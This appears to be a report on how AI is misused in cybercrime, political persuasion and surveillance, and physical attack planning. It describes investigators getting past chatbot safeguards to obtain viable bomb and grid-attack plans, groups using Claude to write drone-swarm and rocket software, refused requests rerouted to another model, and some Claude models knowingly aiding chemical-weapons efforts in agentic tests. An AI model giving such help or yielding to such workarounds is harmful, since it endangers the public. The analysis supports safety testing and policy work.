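- AI finds weaknesses in the design of ciphers as well as in software.

The first of these would have been hard to foresee when few people paid for access to a general-purpose model. It became much easier once companies sold access to powerful models through API keys, because criminals have long stolen things that are valuable and easy to resell. A developer updating its threat model in 2023 could reasonably have included it.

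### Who gains more, and who repairs the flaws

AI clearly helped attackers in the intrusion cases. Some intrusions went from first access to large-scale theft in a few hours. The Russian-speaking group had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and rework it if they did. Detecting attackers' tools used to force them to make slow, laborious changes, but it may now delay them less. Anthropic says that capable attackers could adapt faster than defenders "at least in theory". That caution is appropriate, because one group's success does not show that attackers generally adapt faster.

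The FBI's figures for 2025 do not show a surge in intrusions due to AI. If AI had already given attackers a large overall advantage, one might expect intrusions to rise faster than other internet crime. Ransomware complaints rose by 14%, and data breaches, which had fallen the year before, rose by 24%, while complaints of all kinds rose by at least 16%. However, these figures end before most of Anthropic's newer cases and before Mythos Preview. Models of cyber risk predict larger increases, and the figures for 2026 will be a better test of them.

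Some defences work however good the attacker's AI is. When victims report a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI asks banks to freeze the money, which can stop the thief from collecting it even if the fraudulent email was perfectly written. In 2025 the FBI did this in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. But those cases involved only about a twentieth of all reported losses.

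Familiar precautions also remain useful, since most of the attackers relied on stolen passwords, exposed services and outdated software. The FBI calls prompt updating one of the most cost-effective steps an organisation can take. But updating has become harder because AI finds so many flaws, which is also why it is useful to defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that models now discover more flaws than people can easily check, rank and repair.

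Checking an attack can take much longer than developing it. In the work on AES, Mythos developed its attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Software flaws are often quicker to confirm, because running the attack shows whether it works, but someone still has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else.

Suppose a company can check and repair 100 flaws a month and receives 80 reports, so it keeps up. If AI raises the number of reports to 300, the backlog grows by 200 a month, and after six months 1,200 reported flaws are waiting for repair. A better tool for finding flaws would make the company's position worse unless it also sped up repairs. The backlog is dangerous to the extent that attackers with similar tools find the same flaws before the company repairs them.

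Mosk's study of Project Glasswing suggests that large firms can keep up with repairs as they disclose more flaws, since the firms in the project did not become slower at fixing them. But those firms had money, engineers and a head start, which a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings lacks. The strain therefore probably falls mainly on smaller organisations and everyone who depends on their software.

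HAWK was an unusually easy case for defenders because its designers could remove the danger by withdrawing their proposal. When a flaw is in software that people already use, a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers will therefore depend heavily on how quickly ordinary organisations can install fixes, and testing a model before release cannot measure that.

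## Political security: surveillance, persuasion and deception

The evidence on political misuse of AI is less direct than the evidence on computer crime. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues listed six threats to political security:

- Governments automate the analysis of images, sound and intelligence data to suppress dissent.
- Forgers make realistic videos of leaders saying inflammatory things that they never said.
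- Campaigns send voters in swing districts disinformation tailored to each person.
- Propagandists use AI to find influential people in a social network, then make them offers or target them with falsehoods.
- Bots flood a channel with false or distracting material until real information is hard to find.
- Someone uses a media platform's ranking algorithm to steer users towards some content and away from the rest.

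They thought these threats were most serious in authoritarian states, and expected that it would be harder to stop such governments from making full use of AI than to protect public debate in democracies. Most of the large experiments since then have studied persuasion in democracies, where researchers can recruit voters and publish what they find, so the best-measured threat may not be the largest.

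### Surveillance and repression

According to Brundage and colleagues, many authoritarian governments in 2018 could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to use it efficiently. AI lowers the cost by picking out the material human analysts need to see. If a city's 10,000 cameras recorded 240,000 hours of video a day, watching all of it would take 30,000 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With software that could select the one hour in a thousand that mattered, the city would need only 30.

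For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to record information about residents and investigate people whom a central database had flagged. Grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door. Some rules were very simple, such as flagging a driver who was not the car's registered owner. A government can therefore do great harm with software that tests of advanced AI would not cover.

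There is also evidence that surveillance technology helps governments prevent protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology with records of unrest. Governments bought more of it after unrest, and places that had bought more had less unrest later, even when the weather favoured protests. Facial recognition has no effect without cameras and police officers, so this result is better evidence about the whole surveillance system than about the software alone.

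Surveillance can be repressive even when it is inaccurate. In one of the 2018 scenarios, police detain an angry office worker after a "predictive civil disruption system" flags him. He has written online rants and bought smoke bombs for a protest, and an officer tells him not to argue with the system's 99.9% accuracy. Suppose a city of 10 million contains 100 people who are planning violence, and the system classifies 99.9% of both dangerous and harmless people correctly. It would flag nearly all of the 100, along with about 10,000 harmless people, so only about 1% of the people flagged would be dangerous. A police force that answered to the courts would have to regard this as a failure. A government that wants to frighten its critics might not mind, because wrongful arrests also discourage dissent.

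General-purpose chatbots have had a smaller documented role. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring social media. One user wanted help with a proposal for tracking Uyghurs' movements. The surveillance itself would have run on other systems.

Private individuals can also build tools for political surveillance, as the French-speaking hacktivist did. The hacktivist needed stolen data, though, while a state can often collect the data it wants legally.

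### Do covert campaigns find an audience?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to change the opinions of a target audience. In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. It was one of the first threat models for influence operations that use language models.

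Language models might change who runs propaganda operations, how those people behave and what content they produce. Cheaper text might attract new actors, including firms that sell propaganda. Existing actors could publish more and hold automated conversations with their targets. Their messages might become more persuasive. The messages might also become harder to detect, because a model can word each one differently, while human operators often paste the same text repeatedly.

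Goldstein and colleagues divided the path to harm into four stages at which someone could intervene: building the model, gaining access to it, spreading the content and changing people's beliefs. A developer directly controls only the first two. Separating the stages is useful because an operation with excellent text can still fail for lack of readers.

Many of the operations that developers have disclosed seem to have failed in this way. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, and rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. But a company is more likely to catch clumsy operators than skilled ones, and these cases predate the best current models.

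*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that a Russian-linked propaganda site published before and after it adopted generative AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. This supports the prediction that AI would make propaganda easier to produce. That also makes it easier to flood a channel with noise, although the larger output is not evidence that readers had more trouble finding accurate news.

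Bots promoted political messages in the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election, but Brundage and colleagues were similarly unsure how much these bots had changed public opinion.

### Persuasion in conversation

Two sets of experiments published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can change political views. In the first, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and had each talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

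On a 100-point scale, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Science in Poland reports that these effects were about four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Such shifts do not necessarily change votes, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 is only slightly less hostile to a candidate and will probably vote as before.

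The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and Scientific American describes those results as even more striking. The largest shift came from around 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that this shift reached double digits on the same kind of scale. Voters probably had weaker views on that question than on two famous politicians. In the US presidential experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

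In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the experiments published in *Science*, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

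Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Later training could matter more, as two versions of GPT-4o that were equal in size but differed in this training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Extra training for persuasion also made a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, as persuasive as one of those versions. A developer therefore cannot assume that only the largest models can produce effective propaganda, or that restricting access to its own models will prevent others from using persuasive AI.

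The instruction that made models most persuasive was to give people facts and evidence, but it also made some models less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o received this instruction, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Accuracy probably falls because a model runs out of sound evidence as it tries to supply more.

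Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through such a chatbot without intending to.

### Tailored messages and human rivals

These experiments count against the 2018 forecast of personalised disinformation, at least in its original form. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it more persuasive by only 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found that GPT-4's tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than its generic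 ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result in the United States. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas the much larger British experiments did.

Personalisation has worked much better in phishing than in political persuasion. This makes sense because a fraudulent email has to look as if it comes from someone who knows the recipient, whereas a good argument about taxes can persuade strangers.

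AI's advantage over people in persuasion is better established. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) analyses 16,088 conversations and compares several leading models with five groups of human persuaders, including professional political canvassers. The models changed attitudes more than the experts did. The comparison covered only written conversation, so it could not measure any advantages canvassers may have in person.

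Changes in opinion and action do not always occur together. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot about one of eight real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

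The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first study (0.05) and not significant in either study. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A developer that tested only for changes of opinion could therefore miss that a model is good at mobilising supporters. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not extend to voting or joining a protest.

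### The problem of getting people to listen

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. The study addressed a threat actor that most threat models leave out, the company that runs the chatbot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could also steer its users less conspicuously.

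The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. People in one of those two groups then each had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

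| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert approach, partly because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the covert group. This was so even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. They estimate that reaching as many people without those changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

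Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert instruction affected only the 60% of people it reached, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a discussion devoted to the subject. The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as quickly as those in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, four times the covert instruction's average effect across all participants.

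The result is reassuring about chatbots that insert political remarks into unrelated conversations, but less so about conversations in which users bring up politics themselves. In an additional test, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A user who asks a chatbot which candidate has the better housing policy creates a similar opportunity for covert persuasion.

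A small average effect could also matter if one company reached most of the electorate. In a country of 10 million voters who all used the same chatbot, a shift of one percentage point would be 100,000 votes. But the experiment's one-point estimate was not distinguishable from zero, and voters might be harder to persuade on a more familiar issue.

A campaign would have to pay for people's attention, as the researchers did with their participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that ordinary campaign persuasion costs about $100 per persuaded voter, assuming that an advertisement costs five cents per viewing and persuades one viewer in 2,000. The computing for an AI conversation also cost about five cents. In one of the paper's experiments, support for the policy was still about five points higher a month after the conversation.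 At that rate, the computing would cost only $1 per person persuaded. Most of a campaign's cost would therefore come from getting people to start talking, which the researchers investigated by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends on how many voters use it, how many of them change their vote, and how long those changes last. Suppose that in an electorate of 5 million, 2% of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot, 4% of those change their vote, and a third of the changes last until election day. The campaign would gain about 1,300 votes, enough to decide only a very close race. An opponent with its own chatbot might cancel out much of that gain.

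### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns that lack an audience can pay to reach one. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to a Poynter count cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, a multiple that is so large mainly because campaigns had spent almost nothing on such advertisements before. About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

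The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, followed the growth of AI-made advertisements during the campaign. By May it had found 33 advertisements and about $20 million in spending. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published in September, reported 164 advertisements and just under $80 million in spending. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that by 11 October the project had found 220 videos and $137 million in spending, and that more than 70% of the videos did not disclose that they used AI.

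The real numbers are probably higher. The project finds advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing, so it misses those whose use of AI is hard to notice. It probably also underestimates the share without a disclaimer, because disclaimers make advertisements easier to find. No federal rule requires disclosure, and *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) connects the missing disclosures with the patchwork of state laws.

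The spending and disclosure figures do not measure deception, since the count includes videos that used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake. Several videos of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, were at the other extreme. An advertisement from his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue that he never gave. According to PolitiFact, the outside group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated advertisements mocking Talarico within several days.

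A third video shows why disclosure alone is a poor test. It showed an AI-generated Talarico reciting social media posts that the real one had written years earlier. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm had labelled the video as AI-generated, but in small print in a corner. Even with the label and real posts, the advertisement could still give a hurried viewer a false impression of what Talarico had said on camera.

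The forecast of fabricated video has therefore come true. Threat models for propaganda usually focus on covert operators, but parties and campaigns openly published some of the most prominent fabrications of 2026. Identifying the sponsor, which is the hardest part of investigating an influence operation, would have done little to prevent these fabrications.

This evidence does not show that the advertisements changed any election result. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, and AI may make an advertisement cheaper without making it more convincing. Comparing candidates who used AI with those who did not would be misleading, because nearly all the sponsors were from one party. A campaign could measure the effect by showing an advertisement in randomly chosen areas, but it would have little reason to publish the findings.

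Some of the harm might not affect the election result. Travis Ridout, who helps direct the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may decide to believe nothing, and that candidates may spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of explaining their policies. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that convincing forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence against them. They thought authoritarian governments would benefit most from a loss of trust, because such governments want to decide what counts as true.

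### Were the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said misinformation was already plentiful and most people consumed little of it because they did not want it, so producing more would change little. Making it more realistic would also have little effect, since crude fakes already satisfied the minority who wanted it. They also doubted that personalised messages were especially persuasive.

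Their argument about personalisation has held up well, and so has the argument about demand, at least for covert campaigns. The demand argument fits the low reach of the operations OpenAI disclosed, and Velez and colleagues' finding that persuasion is hard to deliver to people who are not looking for it.

The argument about quality is weaker now because it concerned content that people read or watch. A chatbot can also answer a reader's objections, and in text it can now persuade better than professionals. Low demand offers little protection against advertising, which reaches people who never asked for it. Simon and his co-authors were right to doubt that AI would soon overwhelm elections with falsehoods, but their reasons apply less to chatbots that people already consult and to advertisements that wealthy sponsors show them.

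### Testing for persuasion before release

A developer can measure how persuasive a new model is much as it measures uplift. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss the minimum wage or immigration with a model from one of four companies, or to a placebo, and then asked about their views. Such a test gives a clear number, but the number is much harder to interpret than the result of a hacking test.

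Persuasion is not harmful in itself. A voter who changes her mind after hearing accurate arguments for a basic income has lost nothing and may be better informed. The harm comes when someone deceives many people or secretly pushes a whole population in one direction. A trial that tests people individually cannot measure the effect of this on public debate.

As in computer security, lawful and malicious requests can look the same. A charity volunteer, a student preparing for a debate and the operator of a thousand fake accounts may all ask for a persuasive case for nuclear disarmament. Monitoring their accounts may distinguish them, but only after the system is released.

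Even monitoring how a model is used may not prevent misuse by a government. The government's requests may be legal under local law, and it can use an open-weight model if a company refuses them. Surveillance also depends on ordinary abilities such as translating, summarising and recognising faces, so a high score on a test of any of these does not show whether a model will be used for repression.

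Institutions disagree about whether to test for these risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. It said that the framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would continue to forbid political manipulation in its rules and to investigate influence operations.

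The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published three months later, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, computer attacks and loss of control. This risk covers AI that helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Manipulation qualifies because the EU AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include dangers that cause no deaths or measurable financial loss.

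The field experiment partly supports OpenAI's position, because a model's persuasiveness in a paid conversation poorly predicted its effect in everyday use. But OpenAI's criteria would exclude almost any political harm, however serious, because damage to an election is not measured in deaths. The EU also has a good practical reason to require testing, since later training can make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, and a developer who never measures persuasiveness might not notice.

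The most useful tests would examine the finished product as well as the model's maximum persuasiveness. A developer can check whether its chatbot raises political subjects unprompted, and whether it favours one side when users ask about them. The developer can fix both problems before release, and the results of these checks are easier to interpret than a persuasion score because they do not depend on how many people a propagandist might reach.

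## Physical security: drones, robots, weapons and attack planning

Besides information, an attack on people or infrastructure requires a person or machine to obtain materials, get to a place and act there. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to contribute mainly by controlling the machine. Much of the evidence since then concerns people asking chatbots for advice, which their examples did not cover.

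### The forecasts

Brundage and colleagues expected terrorists to use commercial drones and driverless vehicles as weapons. Automation would let unskilled people do things that used to take training, such as shooting accurately with a rifle that aims itself. One person could do more damage by directing many machines, and swarms of robots could cooperate faster than human pilots. Autonomous machines would also let attackers be far away, or long gone, when the attack happened. In one scenario, a cleaning robot kills a finance minister, and the police can trace the robot only to the shop where somebody bought it with cash.

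They also expected defences to fall behind for a while. A large email provider can filter spam for all its users at once, but a physical attack can happen anywhere, and most crowded places can't afford the equipment that airports and military bases use to detect or stop drones. They thought some of the most worrying attacks might come from individuals and small groups with very unusual aims, who are hard to anticipate.

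### Drones and weapons software

Part of this had already happened. The Islamic State group used modified drones against Iraqi and US forces in 2017, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), and the 2018 report also mentions drone attacks by Hamas. People piloted these drones, so AI made no difference. Cheap hobby drones gave such groups a way to attack from the air. Counting every drone attack as AI misuse therefore exaggerates AI's role.

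The case closest to the forecast of swarms is in Anthropic's September 2026 account of operations it disrupted. A Russia-based team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets without human approval. Anthropic believes they were freelancers rather than a state body, although they claimed state funding. They tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not mention any flights.

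A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

In both cases, AI did programming that would otherwise have taken skilled people. But the users in Anthropic's weapons-software cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. The cases are therefore good evidence that AI speeds up the work of experienced weapons developers, but not that it can turn a beginner into one, which the 2018 forecast about unskilled attackers would require.

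Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemen group's requests. By the time the company banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude. Early detection matters because a ban doesn't remove software that a model has already written.

The failed rocket test is only mildly reassuring about the future. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, notes that improving conventional weapons has typically required highly trained people. The team has developed new tests of this work, and Anthropic reports that models are making consistent progress on simulated weapons-development tasks.

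### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, is the most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both main factions had used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning, keeping operations secret and reviewing past missions. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates this use back to 2023 and reports that one former fighter said AI had changed how his group organised its attacks.

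AI probably made some difference to the group's raids, since people who took part say it did. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody can compare these raids with the ones the group would have planned without AI, and former members may misremember or exaggerate. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Juelich acknowledges the study's limitations and thinks AI's help may for now be confined to planning and troubleshooting. Such help is probably more useful to a group that already has weapons and fighters than to a beginner with neither.

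*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. Authorities also say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

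These cases show that attackers consult chatbots, but not that chatbots made the attacks possible or more deadly. People planned shootings long before chatbots existed. If half of all adults used chatbots, about half of plotters would probably use them too, even if they learned nothing useful. To show that a chatbot made a difference, investigators would need to find something the attacker could not do before consulting it. Conversation records could sometimes reveal this, so a court case may eventually provide better evidence than a count of plots.

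A chatbot could also contribute to an attack without giving useful instructions, by strengthening someone's resolve to carry it out. ICCT cites research suggesting that features of chatbots can reinforce radicalisation. A test of a chatbot's planning ability would not measure this effect.

### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ordinary chatbots would help plan an attack. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026), is dated October 2026 and became public in November. The investigators chose the four chatbots most widely used in April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

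After discussions with experts, the researchers chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and identified them only by letter in the results, so readers cannot match the results to particular companies' products.

All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards in every case. The chatbots refused requests or removed information, or the companies suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these measures with techniques that GAO calls common. To check the plans, they did further research, conducted surveillance and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News.

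Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, replied that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of protection. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Their claim is credible, but only another round of tests could show how much the improvements helped.

GAO's findings are strong evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 were inadequate, since one success per chatbot is enough to show that each could fail. But the investigators tested each chatbot only once, so the findings do not show that the safeguards nearly always fail. If every test had the same independent chance of success, four successes in four tests would give 95% confidence only that this chance was above about 47%. Even that rate would be alarming, because an attacker who fails can try again. One test per chatbot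 is also too few to rank the companies, even if GAO had named them.

The tests are much weaker evidence about uplift, because no second team attempted the same task with only a search engine. GAO states in its summary that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That time saving is plausible, but the tests did not measure it, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

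An uplift trial like the one by Gupta and colleagues could measure how much AI helps people plan attacks. For conventional attacks, it might show that AI affects the quality of plans less than the time people take to write them, since so much of the information is already public.

Nobody carried out the attacks either, and the investigators consulted experts about which parts of the plans they could check safely. "Viable" therefore means that a plan looked sufficient to people who understand such attacks. A real attacker would still have to obtain what the plan required, make it work and avoid the police. The Yemen group had engineers and hardware, but its rocket test still seems to have failed.

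Two other groups have tested chatbots with requests about violence. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, posed as 13-year-old boys. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies, sent terrorism-related requests to a larger set of models.

| Testers | Models or chatbots | Result |
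|---|---|---|
| GAO | 4 | All four produced information that GAO judged viable |
| CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate | 10 | Eight helped in over half of their responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 27 | About a third gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorists |

The results differ partly because the testers asked for different things and had different standards for what counted as help. All three tests measured whether a chatbot would assist, not whether its help would make an attack more likely to succeed. The results still support the argument in Breaking Defense that companies should give conventional attacks more attention.

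### Why companies worry most about biological and chemical weapons

Nearly all published frontier safety policies set triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Zhang. The policies concentrate on disasters, even though guns and homemade bombs are much more common. If a model created a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that killed a million people, the expected death toll would be 100, the same as from ten attacks that each killed ten. Biological weapons could be especially destructive because a contagious disease can spread far beyond its release site.

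The companies also focus on these weapons because they require expertise that a model might supply. But attackers face other obstacles too. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone attacking with a drone has to obtain a dangerous payload as well as the drone. Developed countries have long had reasonably effective controls on materials for explosives, and security services uncover many plots, including some that involve attempts to buy dangerous materials. Biological and chemical weapons also require laboratory work, and most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could not complete the core laboratory tasks even with the equipment provided.

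These barriers are a good reason to doubt that a chatbot alone would enable a novice to make such a weapon, but they are less reassuring about people who already work in laboratories. Anthropic's September account includes five cases of possible biological misuse, all by working scientists. In one, a researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme. In another, a filter blocked a request for help applying for a grant to research how to make a virus spread more easily.

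That request came through a platform that gave scientists unauthorised access to Claude. The platform's operator later arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant to harm anyone, so it is uncertain whether the cases meet the definition of malicious use. The users may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A developer that judged requests only by the sender's intentions would have found nothing wrong with most of these researchers.

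Developers have become less confident in ruling out biological risks from their strongest models. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards, which restrict a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both beneficial and harmful uses.

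This is a sensible precaution, but the restrictions affect researchers working on vaccines, and the evidence that the model would help anyone build a weapon remains uncertain. Reflection AI, by contrast, rated the added risk of its open-weight model Beam as limited.

Whether a model helps with a harmful request can also depend on how people use it. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in certain settings where they operated a computer. In some tests they knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Newer models have replaced these two, but the finding is a reason to test models as agents as well as in conversation.

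### How robots change the question

Physical barriers protect people partly because a chatbot can only give advice, and someone else has to do the work. A capable robot could do some of that work. Two results from November 2026 suggest how close robots are to being able to do so.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

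The factory result shows reliable work in a prepared setting, where the robot handles similar parts over and over. A long series of different tasks would be much harder. If a job had 20 steps and the robot had an independent 96% chance of completing each, it would finish the whole job only 44% of the time. We can't infer from either result how well a robot would do delicate laboratory work or other tasks that an attacker would find difficult.

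The simulation result has a lower success rate but may matter more for misuse. Getting a robot to do a new job has usually required a specialist. If a general-purpose model can control the robot, a person could describe the job in ordinary language. That would resemble the "just add your own goals" systems that Brundage and colleagues placed in the longer term.

For now, a humanoid robot would add little to what most attackers can do, because a person can already carry a bag or drive a car more reliably. Robots would add more risk where they did something people cannot, such as coordinating hundreds of drones, or where they spared the attacker danger or arrest. An assessment of a robot model should therefore use a human attacker as one of its baselines.

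Attackers may not need their own robots. Brundage and colleagues warned that hackers could take over machines in homes and workplaces. In one cyber case Anthropic describes, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. Anthropic reports only the claim, but it shows how a computer intrusion could become a physical danger.

Defenders can control robot hardware more easily than software. The manufacturer DJI had about 70% of the consumer drone market in 2018, and Brundage and colleagues suggested that a few large firms could build in protection against hacking and tampering. Manufacturers can also program drones to stay away from airports, and shops can refuse to sell to suspicious customers. These measures don't work on software that anyone can download. They also become less effective as more companies make robots and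 people learn to build their own.

### Safety tests for robot models

Traditional robot safety is mostly about avoiding collisions. A robot that follows spoken instructions also has to recognise when an action would be dangerous in its surroundings. "Put the bottle on the shelf" is a harmless request unless the bottle contains bleach and the shelf is in a nursery. A filter that checks only the wording of the request would miss that danger.

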